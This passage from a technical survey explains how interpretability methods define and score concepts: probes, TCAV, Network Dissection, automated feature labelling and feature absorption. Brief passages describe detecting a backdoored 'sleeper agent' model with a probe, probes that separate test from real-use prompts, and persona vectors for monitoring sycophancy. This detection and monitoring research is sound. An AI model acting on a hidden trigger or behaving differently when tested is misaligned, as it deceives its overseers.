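1. Collect inputs and give each a label y, which is 1 if the concept applies and 0 if it does not.
2. Run the network on each input and record the activation h at a chosen layer.
3. Find weights w and a number b for which p(y = 1) = σ(w·h + b) is high when the label is 1 and low when it is 0. The sigmoid function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into a probability.
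4. Test the probe on labelled inputs that played no part in step 3.

Suppose a probe for real-use prompts has w = (0, 2) and b = −6. A prompt with activation (7, 3.5) gives w·h + b = 7 − 6 = 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73. The training penalty for this prompt is −log 0.73 = 0.31 if its label is "real use" and −log 0.27 = 1.31 if its label is "test". Training adjusts w and b to make the average penalty small.

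The fourth step is necessary because a probe can fit almost any small sample. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 concepts, such as "dog" and "building", in the image classifier ResNet50. They trained each probe on 50 images with the concept and 50 without it. All 148 probes sorted their training images perfectly, but they averaged 81% accuracy on new images. An activation in this network contains far more numbers than there were training images, so many boundaries separate the two groups, and different optimisation algorithms can find different ones.

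The 81% measures agreement with one set of labels, on images from the same collection. It does not show that the network uses what the probe detects. Barez and colleagues point out that a low figure would not show that the network lacks the concept, since the network might encode it in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

### Difference of means and contrast pairs

A simpler method subtracts the mean activation of the negative examples, μ⁻, from that of the positive examples, μ⁺, to get the direction v = μ⁺ − μ⁻. An input counts as positive if it scores above the midpoint between the two groups' average scores. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) computes such directions from 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative examples per concept. It uses this method instead of logistic regression because earlier work found that directions computed from means have more causal influence on a model's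 output.

The difference of means and a classifier can give quite different directions. Suppose each activation has two numbers. A concept adds 2 to the first, while an unrelated property adds a varying amount n to both. Negative examples have activations (n, n) and positive ones (2 + n, n), so the difference of means is about (2, 0). If n varies widely, the first number alone separates the examples badly. Subtracting the second number from the first cancels n, leaving 0 for every negative example and 2 for every positive one. A good classifier will therefore use the direction (1, −1), even though the concept has no effect on the second number.

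*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the classifier's direction a filter, because it is the best direction for reading the concept. It calls the difference of means a pattern, because it describes how activations move when the concept changes. The distinction goes back to a 2014 neuroimaging paper by Haufe and colleagues. The 2026 paper favours the pattern for specifying a concept. Its evidence comes from Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the land or water background usually matches the kind of bird. Results improved steadily as the direction moved from the filter towards the pattern.

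Averaging removes random noise but not confounders, which are other properties that correlate with the intended concept in the data. Suppose 90% of the waterbirds in a sample and 10% of the landbirds have water behind them. If bird type and background each add their own direction to the activation, the difference of means contains the full bird-type direction plus 0.8 times the water direction.

Contrast pairs are a way to keep confounders out, because the two inputs in a pair are alike except for the concept, like the user and evaluator prompts that Heidari and colleagues used. Averaging the differences within the pairs gives the same v as before. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) describes an alternative that flips the sign of each difference at random and then finds the first principal component, which is the axis along which the results vary most. *On the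 Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes a version that subtracts the average difference from each difference instead of flipping signs.

That small change can produce a perpendicular direction from the same pairs. If half of the differences are (2, 1) and half are (2, −1), the average is (2, 0), and with random flipping the main axis also lies along the first coordinate. Subtracting the average leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose main axis lies along the second coordinate.

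Pairs can also work for reasons that have little to do with their topic. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to behave dangerously only when a trigger appears in the prompt. Each pair contained a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, answered once with yes and once with no. None included an example of the trigger or the dangerous behaviour. The resulting direction still identified triggered prompts with an AUROC above 0.99. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggested that the trigger changes the activations so much that many directions would separate the two groups. If so, the direction is useful for detection, but its score is weak evidence that it tracks danger in particular.

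Defining a concept by examples also requires choosing where the labels come from. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) labels arguments as valid or invalid according to the model's own answers, because the aim was to study what the model treats as valid. Labels based on the rules of logic would have been different wherever the model was wrong.

### Control tasks

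A probe with enough capacity might use the activations only to identify each word and then apply a label it memorised during training. Hewitt and Liang devised a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They trained probes on the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model, to assign each word in a sentence one of 45 part-of-speech tags.

In the control task, each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag, which it keeps in every sentence. "Run" might always be tagged as an adjective, for example. These tags did not exist when ELMo was trained, so ELMo could not have represented them, and a probe can do well only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

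| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 units could have achieved much of its score by memorising. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

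*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task gives "love" only one tag, although the word can be a noun or a verb in English. This makes the task unlike language and easy for a probe that only memorises. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how easily a probe can extract the labels, so that a complicated probe gets less credit for succeeding.

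Researchers still use control tasks, with the random labels adapted to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will help it solve a task when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 probes at the main layers scored higher than the second control, by an average of 0.284 in AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

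High selectivity helps rule out memorising, but it does not identify which property the probe detects. German nouns begin with a capital letter, so a probe for nouns in German text could detect capitals instead and still be highly selective, doing well on the real labels and badly on random ones.

### Concept vectors

The most influential version of this approach for images was TCAV, or Testing with Concept Activation Vectors. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced it in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) to measure how much a concept such as "striped" matters to a classification such as "zebra". They define the concept by choosing a set of examples, here striped images, and fit a linear classifier that separates the activations of these images from those of random images. The concept's vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, so it is the direction w of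 a linear probe, scaled to length one.

The next step is to check whether moving along v would raise the network's score for "zebra". Let g(h) be that score as a function of the activation h. For a zebra photo x, the sensitivity is S(x) = ∇g(h(x)) · v, where the gradient ∇g lists how fast the score changes with each number in h. If the gradient is (0.5, −0.2) and v is (0.6, 0.8), then S(x) = 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14, so a tiny step towards "striped" would raise the score. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photos for which S(x) is positive. If S(x) is positive for 85 out of 100 photos, the TCAV score is 0.85, regardless of the size of the individual sensitivities.

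Even a meaningless collection of images will produce some vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random images, and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. Passing this test shows that the chosen examples differ from random images in some way that consistently affects the class score, though not necessarily in the way the researcher had in mind. When Kim and colleagues built a vector from pictures of CEOs and used it to rank pictures of stripes, the top three showed pinstripes, perhaps because of the suits and ties CEOs wear.

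The counterexamples also help define the concept. Close-up photos of striped cloth differ from random photos in having both stripes and a repeating pattern that fills the frame. Kim and colleagues also fitted "relative" vectors, using dotted and meshed textures as the counterexamples for stripes, so that a repeating pattern no longer distinguishes the two groups.

Later studies examined how the results depend on the examples and the layer. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) reports that adding examples generally makes the vector more stable, but that a larger set can still represent the intended concept poorly. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) compared TCAV scores across eight layers of an image classifier. Whether a concept raised or lowered a class score was mostly the same across layers, with a mean consistency of 0.868, but consistency fell below 0.2 for 7 of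 96 concept-class combinations.

### Overlap between a unit and a label

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) looks for a concept that matches a given unit, rather than starting from a concept and looking for a direction as TCAV does. Bau, Zhou and colleagues applied the method to convolutional networks, in which each unit produces a map with one activation for each part of the image. They compared these maps with Broden, a collection of images in which people had marked the regions showing 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts and materials.

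For each unit, the method finds the threshold that only 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed across the whole dataset. It enlarges each activation map to the size of its image and marks the area above the threshold, M. For each concept, it then computes the intersection over union of M and the labelled area L, summed over the images: IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|. Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04, and label the unit with its highest-scoring concept.

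Suppose a dataset contains 10 million pixels, and a unit's marked area covers 50,000 of them. People have labelled 30,000 pixels as "dog", and 16,000 of these lie in the marked area. The union contains 50,000 + 30,000 − 16,000 = 64,000 pixels, so the IoU is 16,000/64,000 = 0.25. This is high for this method, since example units on Bau and colleagues' project page have values such as 0.087, 0.142 and 0.293.

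Suppose someone adds the label "fur", which covers 60,000 pixels, 30,000 of them in the marked area. Its IoU is 30,000/80,000 = 0.375, so the unit now counts as a fur detector instead of a dog detector, although the network has not changed. The fixed threshold also limits the scores. A label that covers a million pixels cannot score above 50,000/1,000,000 = 0.05, even if the unit never responds to anything else.

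Bau and colleagues asked people whether the labels were descriptive. For the highest convolutional layer of one network, people accepted 71% of the labels, compared with 91% of labels written by other people. The gap was wider for the lowest layer (37% compared with 82%), partly because Broden had too few labels for simple colours and textures. Later work raised IoU scores by combining concepts into richer labels, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", an example given in the survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023).

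Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) extend the idea behind the overlap score in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. They define a concept as a set of data points, and say that a sparse autoencoder learns the concept to the extent that the inputs activating some unit or group of units match that set. They prove that a single unit in a standard sparse autoencoder can separate a concept from the rest of the data only if a flat boundary puts the whole concept on one side and everything else on the other.

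For example, suppose activations are single numbers, and the concept covers values from 15 to 25 while all other inputs lie below 10 or above 30. No single cut-off separates the two groups, but a rule that requires two units to be active can, if one is active above 12 and the other below 28. This rule matches the labelled set perfectly, but it also accepts 13 and 27, which lie in ranges with no labelled examples. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such a match reveals little about unfamiliar inputs.

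Defining a concept by a set of examples has several advantages. Researchers with the same network, data and settings can repeat each other's measurements, and someone who objects to a result can point to a particular label. Researchers also don't need to agree on a definition in words. To define "curly", Kim and colleagues suggest collecting pictures of hairstyles and textures, and some of their experiments used only 30 images from a search engine. The approach can also measure mismatches between a network's concepts and ours. If a unit is active for tigers and cars, Zhang and colleagues treat the combined set as a concept of the network, which seems incoherent to people only because they have no word for it.

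### One network, two datasets

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested how much concept-based explanations depend on the labelled data. They took a ResNet18 that sorts photos into 365 kinds of scene and explained it twice with the same methods, first using 19,733 labelled images from the ADE20k dataset and then using 10,103 from Pascal.

Ramaswamy and colleagues examined 123 units with Network Dissection and found that 60 received very different labels from the ADE20k and Pascal datasets. Unit 239, for example, was labelled a pool-table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal. The score for the other dataset's label was usually below the 0.04 cut-off, which suggests that most of these units did not detect both concepts. They also used a simpler method that predicts the network's output from the labelled objects in each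 image. For the scene "hockey arena", the most important concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal.

For TCAV, they fitted two vectors for each of 32 concepts, one on ADE20k and one on Pascal, and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average similarity was below 0.1, even though the vectors did well on their own datasets, with a mean AUROC of 0.92 for ADE20k and 0.88 for Pascal. For example, the two vectors for "rock" had AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.83 but a cosine similarity of −0.02.

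Low cosines are easy to overinterpret, because two directions can have a low cosine and still rank inputs identically. For example, if the second number in every activation is the same, (1, 5) and (1, −5) give the same ranking, although their cosine is −0.92. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, found that ordinary cosine can be a very poor predictor of how well a probe trained on one dataset will classify examples from another, accounting for only 6% of the variation in the worst case. A version that gives more weight to directions in which the data vary more accounted for at least 93% in every case.

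The two "rock" vectors might therefore sort images more similarly than their cosine suggests. For TCAV, however, a vector's component along an axis matters even if the data do not vary along that axis. Suppose inputs differ only in their first coordinate, so that the vectors (1, 5) and (1, −5) rank them identically. If the gradient of a class score is (1, 1), its dot products with these vectors are 6 and −4, so the concept would appear to raise the score with the first vector and lower it with the second. The changed unit labels do not depend on cosines.

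Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the explanations differ because the datasets do. For example, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images. They recommend choosing labelled images that resemble the network's training data, but note that few suitable collections exist. They tested each method on a single network, so the size of the effect may differ for other networks. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) reports a similar result. The cosine between probes for orientation from two categories of data was at most 0.20, though this was still usually higher than the cosine between probes for different concepts.

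### Which shared property a vector follows

The positive examples of a concept share many properties. Photos of horses, for example, tend to show grass, fences and four-legged animals. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested how well a probe could perform using such properties alone. They first trained an ordinary probe for "horse" and collected images without horses that it classified as horses. They then trained a second probe to distinguish these false positives from other images without horses, so its training data contained no horses.

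Across the 148 concepts, these second probes identified the original concept with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones. The average cosine between the two was 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet". Some similarity is expected, because the second probe's training examples were selected using the first. The 74% accuracy is stronger evidence than the cosine, because it shows that properties found in examples without horses are enough for most of the ordinary probe's accuracy. In Fodor's terms, the labels fit "horse" and "horse or something in a horse-like setting" nearly equally well.

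Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, reviews TCAV and Network Dissection from a philosopher's point of view. Räz accepts that they provide evidence that networks learn relations between concepts, as when an airplane detector helps a scene classifier recognise hangars. But Räz argues that both methods leave the meaning of a concept underdetermined because they rely on a partial extension, that is, only some of the things the concept applies to.

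Network Dissection also has what the philosopher Bas van Fraassen called the "bad lot" problem. The best hypothesis on a list may still be false if the true one is missing, and this list contains only concepts that someone has labelled. Letting people inspect the images avoids the fixed list, but the same region can fit several concepts. Räz suggests that the network may be detecting "a shiny tube with horizontal bars" where we see a plane. TCAV gives users more control because it doesn't limit the number or variety of examples. They could add pictures of shiny pipes as counterexamples to "plane", but they would have to think of that alternative first.

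Räz recommends checking whether different methods find the same concept, and testing them on synthetic images in which the intermediate concepts also have labels. Agreement between methods should raise our confidence if their errors are independent. But if two methods use the same photos, in which every plane is shiny, they may both find shininess instead of planes. Synthetic images could separate the two concepts by including dull planes and shiny pipes, but someone still has to decide which properties to vary.

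## Defining a concept by a written description: how features get labels and how labels are scored

Network Dissection can label a unit only with a concept that someone has already marked in the images. A language model can instead write a label in its own words. Researchers now label most features this way, because a sparse autoencoder may have millions of them and nobody could read the examples for each one. A label such as "days of the week" is a description, and therefore an intension. But researchers nearly always score it by its extension, checking whether the inputs it covers are the ones that activate the feature. The score depends on which inputs they check.

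### From activating examples to a label

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the standard procedure. They applied it to the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, and used the much stronger GPT-4 to write the labels:

1. Run the network on a large body of text and collect the excerpts that activate the neuron most strongly.
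2. Show GPT-4 these excerpts with the activation at each token, and ask for a short description of what activates the neuron.
3. Give GPT-4 the description and further excerpts without the activations, and have it predict the activation at each token.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations.

The last two steps are known as simulation scoring. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the activations, and 0 means there is no linear relation. Suppose the actual activations at four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 4, and GPT-4 predicts 0, 0, 10 and 0. The correlation is 0.87, even though GPT-4 missed one of the two active tokens, because the strongest activation affects the correlation most.

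According to OpenAI's summary page of the same title, GPT-4 labelled all 307,200 neurons. More than 1,000 of the labels scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly, probably in part because many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, adapted the procedure to sparse autoencoders and found that labels for autoencoder features scored higher than labels for neurons. They collected activations over 10 million tokens of web text and showed the labelling model 40 short excerpts for each feature. One label began "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change".

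Paulo and colleagues argue that a label should work as a yes-or-no classifier, since a typical feature is inactive on nearly all text. In their detection scoring, a language model uses the label to decide whether the feature is active anywhere in an excerpt. In a variant called fuzzing, some tokens in the excerpt are marked, and the model decides whether the feature is active on those tokens. A label that identifies the right word but not the context the feature needs can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection. Human ratings of some of the labels had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores.

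In each of these methods, a second language model applies the label. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) object in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* that a high simulation score may reflect that model's skill at guessing patterns instead of the quality of the label. A low score can also be misleading, since Paulo and colleagues found that labels scored lower when the scoring model was smaller.

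### How the choice of inputs changes the score

Suppose a feature is labeled "days of the week". Of 100,000 excerpts, 2,000 mention a day of the week and 1,000 activate the feature, but only 300 do both. The feature responds strongly to "Wednesday", weakly to some place names, and not at all to most other days. The 20 excerpts with the highest activations all mention Wednesday, so anyone who checks only these will find the label right every time.

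In the whole collection, only 300 of the 2,000 excerpts the label covers activate the feature, so its precision is 15%. It covers 300 of the 1,000 excerpts that activate the feature, so its recall is 30%. The F1 score combines precision and recall as 2 × 0.15 × 0.30 / (0.15 + 0.30) = 0.20. A large random sample of the collection would give about the same figures.

Accuracy would hide the problem. The label is correct on 97.6% of the excerpts, since most of them neither mention a day nor activate the feature. But a label that matched no excerpts would be correct on 99%.

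Paulo and colleagues scored each feature on 100 activating and 100 non-activating excerpts. With the figures above, the label would cover about 30 of the activating excerpts and 2 of the others. Detection scoring would show the low recall, but precision would appear to be 30/32, or 94%, because the sample contains equal numbers of each kind of excerpt. In the collection, non-activating excerpts outnumber activating ones by 99 to 1. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that the selection of non-activating examples needs more work.

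Precision and recall also miss opposite kinds of error. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary neuron that responds to pets. The neuron is active on test images of a dog, a cat and another dog, but not on those of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Label | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
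| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a feature that responds to pets, the overly broad label "animal" has the same recall as "pet", and the overly narrow label "dog" has the same precision. Researchers often check a label by showing people the feature's strongest examples and asking whether the label fits them, but Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this measures only recall.

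They also tested 18 measures by altering correct labels, for example by randomly deleting half the cases a label covered, to see whether the score fell. Only five measures passed, including F1, intersection over union and correlation. AUROC failed, and so did correlation when they computed it on a mixture of top-activating and random inputs, as researchers usually do in simulation scoring.

The choice of examples affects the label as well as its score. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from only the strongest examples were concise and specific but missed many weaker activations, while labels written from the whole range covered more activations but were sometimes too broad to be informative.

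### A test of the best-scoring labels

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, examined 300 of GPT-4's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL, drawn at random from about 1,700 with simulation scores of at least 0.8. They treated a label's meaning as a set of strings. For example, the label "years between 2000 and 2003" stands for "2000", "2001" and so on, as well as phrases like "the year before 2002".

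To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases from each label's set and put each into a sentence. They then checked whether the neuron responded. To measure recall, they searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether the label covered them.

GPT-4's labels had an average precision of 0.64, recall of 0.50 and F1 score of 0.56. Labels paired with random neurons had an F1 score of zero, so GPT-4's labels carried information, but on average they covered only half of the strings that activated their neurons. One neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia.

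Simulation scoring had missed these errors because it used ten excerpts per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001", so half of what the label covers is wrong. If "2001" appears in one excerpt in 1,000, the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts contains it is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. In the other 99.5% of tests, the label can get a perfect score.

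Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affected the model's output in the way their labels implied. If a group of neurons carries the year, then copying their activations from "The year after 2000 is" into "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer from 2024 to 2001. On most tasks, neurons selected by their labels had about as much effect as neurons selected at random, except for neurons labelled as responding to numbers. They found no task in which changing a single neuron had the predicted effect. This may be partly because the model spreads such information over hundreds of neurons, in which case even a perfectly labelled neuron would fail the test.

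Many labels also have no definite extension. Over 30% of the labels in GPT-4's full set contain the phrase "related to". Another label, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", may or may not include question marks. Two people who read it differently could score it differently on the same data. Explaining the label would take more words, which might need explaining too, as in Kripke's example of reinterpreting "count" as "quount".

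Huang and colleagues suggest using a programming language or another formal notation for labels. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduces a structured language for this purpose. Labels written in this language were about as accurate as prose labels, and more concise and consistent.

### Revising labels and trying to break them

In 2023, OpenAI reported that scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples to a label and then revised the label using the neuron's activations on them. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) builds its method around this step. GPT-5 proposes four labels for a feature and writes new text to test each one. It then accepts, revises or rejects each label depending on whether the text activates the feature.

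Neuronpedia, a public library of labelled features, described one feature of the model Qwen3-4B as responding to English negative contractions with "n't". Han and colleagues tested "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the feature, and narrowed the label to "can't". They also confirmed that a feature for locks in computer code was inactive on "He turned the lock on the door".

They compared the two sets of labels on generative accuracy, which measures how reliably text written from a label activates the feature, and predictive accuracy, which measures how well the label predicts activations on existing text. In layer 23 of the model GPT-OSS-20b, generative accuracy rose from 0.12 with Neuronpedia's labels to 0.67 with the revised ones, while predictive accuracy rose only from 0.52 to 0.68. Generative accuracy rose in all 12 layers they tested across three models, though they sampled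 only ten features from each layer. The larger gain in generative accuracy is partly expected because the method revises labels by writing text from them. The results also show that a label can predict activations on existing text fairly well even when text written from it rarely activates the feature.

*SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that an earlier method had labelled as third-person singular verbs. Text written from this label did not activate the feature, which turned out to respond to the word "Hates" in film titles. "Hates" is a third-person singular verb, so the original label was true of every example.

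Some labels attribute an ability to the network, such as reasoning or planning. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested features that are much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. They counted a feature as a reasoning feature only if it was active on reasoning, inactive on text that only borrows the stock phrases of reasoning, and stable when the reasoning was reworded without changing its logic.

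They first inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each feature into text that contained no reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated between 45% and 90% of the features. For the remaining features, a language model wrote texts that activated them without containing reasoning, and paraphrases of reasoning that did not activate them. No feature met all the requirements.

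Ma and colleagues offer a simplified mathematical model of how this could happen. Suppose a sparse autoencoder has perpendicular directions of length 1, and its sparsity penalty has weight λ. The best value for each unit is then the activation's component along that unit's direction, minus λ/2, or zero if the component is smaller than λ/2. Suppose also that reasoning text always has a component of 1 along a direction for the word "wait", and everything else distinctive about it is spread over 100 other directions, with a component of 0.1 along each. The two parts have the same length, because √(100 × 0.1²) = 1. But if λ is 0.4, the unit for "wait" has a value of 0.8 and the other 100 units are all zero.

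If something like this happens in real autoencoders, a network might represent reasoning even if no single feature tracks it. The experiments are therefore evidence against the labels on these features, but much weaker evidence against the idea that the network represents reasoning in some other form.

### Feature absorption

Revising a label helps only if a reasonably short description fits the feature, and sometimes none does. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied features for the first letter of a word, because it is clear which words start with a given letter. They trained linear probes to read the first letter from the activations of Gemma-2-2B, then looked for the sparse autoencoder unit most similar to each probe.

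One unit was active on most words starting with S (F1 score 0.81). But it was inactive on "short", even though the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. Another unit, for variants of "short", was active instead. Removing this second unit's contribution greatly weakened the model's preference for S as the first letter. The effect disappeared if the researchers first removed the part of its direction that lay along the probe's direction for S. The unit for "short" had therefore absorbed the information that the word starts with S.

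Absorption follows from the sparsity penalty. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and the activation for the word "short" is their sum. If each concept has its own unit, both units need a value of 1, for a total of 2. A single unit whose direction is halfway between the two can produce the same activation with a value of √2, or about 1.41. Both solutions reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the second has a smaller penalty, so training favors keeping the "starts with S" unit off for the word "short".

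Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the training loss in a simple case where one concept always implies another. They also found it in every sparse autoencoder they tested on a language model, including hundreds that other researchers had released. Wider and sparser autoencoders had more absorption.

They call the result low recall because they treat the feature as a classifier that misses some words starting with S. Huang and colleagues treat the label as the classifier, so they would call the same fault low precision. An accurate label would have to list the exceptions, as in "starts with S, unless the word is 'short'". Reading the examples that activate the feature would not reveal these exceptions, because the exceptions do not activate it.

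Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for such gaps without using labels. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 excerpts that activated a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts activated the feature. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of interpretability, 82 were active on at most half of them and 23 on at most a fifth.

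People who did not know where the texts came from judged 79% of the imitations that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples. They judged 83% of actual activating texts the same way, so bad imitations explain few of the failures. Most features scored well, but Tian and colleagues had first excluded rare features and those that depend on long passages, which left only 2,061 of the 10,000 they sampled.

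Absorption also occurs in sparse autoencoders trained on visual data. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) start from the requirement that a feature for tennis should be active whenever a feature for tennis rackets is. They found that the general feature sometimes switches off completely, as with "short", and sometimes only weakens as the specific one gets stronger. A threshold on the general feature would then exclude some of the clearest cases of the concept.

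### Labels based on effects and weights

The labels discussed so far describe the inputs that activate a feature, but a feature also affects what the model writes. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) describe a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business and competition. When they amplified it, the model became more likely to write about war. Together, these facts suggest that the feature promotes "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither fact shows alone.

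Gur-Arieh and colleagues proposed two ways to label a feature from its effects. One multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into scores for possible next tokens, and takes the tokens with the highest and lowest results. The other amplifies the feature while the model reads random prompts, then records which tokens' scores change most. In both cases, a language model then turns the list of tokens into a description.

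Each label went through two tests. In the input test, a language model used the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the label passed if the first five had the higher average activation. In the output test, a language model used the label to try to pick out which of three sets of text was written under the influence of the feature, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. Labels based on inputs did better on the input test and labels based on outputs did better on the output test, often by 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining the two kinds of label usually gave the best results on both tests.

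*FADE* (2025) found a similar trade-off. Labels based on the output matrix captured a feature's effects better but scored worse on how well they matched its activations.

The two kinds of label often describe different concepts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared them for 100 features whose labels had passed both tests:

- For 41%, the two labels were similar.
- For 23%, they described different aspects that made sense together.
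- For another 23%, the label based on outputs was a more general version of the label based on inputs.
- For 13%, they had no clear relation.

Labels based on outputs can also reveal parts of a feature's extension that the usual dataset does not contain. Researchers call a feature "dead" if nothing in their dataset activates it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 such features from Gemma-2-2B and wrote new prompts from the tokens that each one promoted or suppressed. These prompts activated 62% of the features in the residual stream and about 9% of the others. So a feature's extension may appear empty only because nobody has tried the right input.

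Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, describe features from the model's weights alone. They calculate which input tokens tend to switch a feature on and which output tokens it promotes. A feature counts as semantic if its top tokens form a coherent group, such as "trusted", "distrust" and "mistrust". On average, 24% of features in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B passed this test for output tokens. These percentages depend on thresholds that Liu and Deng set partly by inspection. Still, in 88% to 100% of pairs, switching off a feature that had passed changed the score of its top token more than switching off a comparable feature that had failed.

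This method uses no inputs, so it avoids the problem of sampling them. But it can find only meanings that single tokens express, so a feature for sarcasm could fail the test even if it tracked sarcasm perfectly. Liu and Deng also found features that influence which earlier words the model attends to. A description of the texts in which these features are active would leave out that influence.

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, distinguish "value-like" from "pointer-like" features. A value-like feature represents fixed information, such as a fact about Paris. A pointer-like feature supports an operation on whatever the prompt contains, such as finding an earlier occurrence of the current phrase and repeating the word that followed it. If that word was "enlarged" in one prompt and "Tuesday" in another, the same feature should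 promote "enlarged" in the first and "Tuesday" in the second.

Hoang and colleagues removed each feature from the model's activations in many contexts and compared the resulting changes in the output scores. Few features of either kind changed the scores in one consistent direction. The effects of value-like features more often stayed within a few directions, while those of pointer-like features were mostly scattered. The study covers only one layer of one model, and the sets of pointer-like features were small, as few as four for one task.

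The result suggests that some features need a different kind of label. "Paris" can be a good label for a value-like feature, and the label's extension is a set of inputs. An adequate label for a copying feature would have to describe how the output depends on the input, so its extension would be a set of input-output pairs.

### From a description to a direction

Researchers can also start with a description and use it to find a direction. The best-known example is Anthropic's 2025 work on persona vectors, which represent character traits such as sycophancy. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), researchers can extract such a vector automatically from only a written description of the trait.

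A language model first uses the description to write questions for the model under study and pairs of instructions, one to display the trait and one to avoid it. The vector is the model's mean activation for answers that display the trait minus its mean activation for answers that do not. Researchers can subtract a multiple of the vector from the model's activations to suppress the trait, or use the vector to monitor for it. A later study made ten vectors, one for each end of the five dimensions of a standard personality model, and combined them by vector arithmetic.

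The method saves a lot of labelling, but errors can arise when a language model turns the description into examples, because the description may be too vague or too broad. In early tests, Tian and colleagues added automatically written labels to the examples they gave GPT-4.1-mini, and the texts it wrote became less likely to activate the feature. They attributed this to labels that were too general.

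The model that writes the sentences may also be unable to apply the description. Huang and colleagues checked GPT-3.5's sentences by hand and found over 95% of them valid. Most of the mistakes involved spelling, because GPT-3.5 receives text as tokens and has no direct access to the letters in them.

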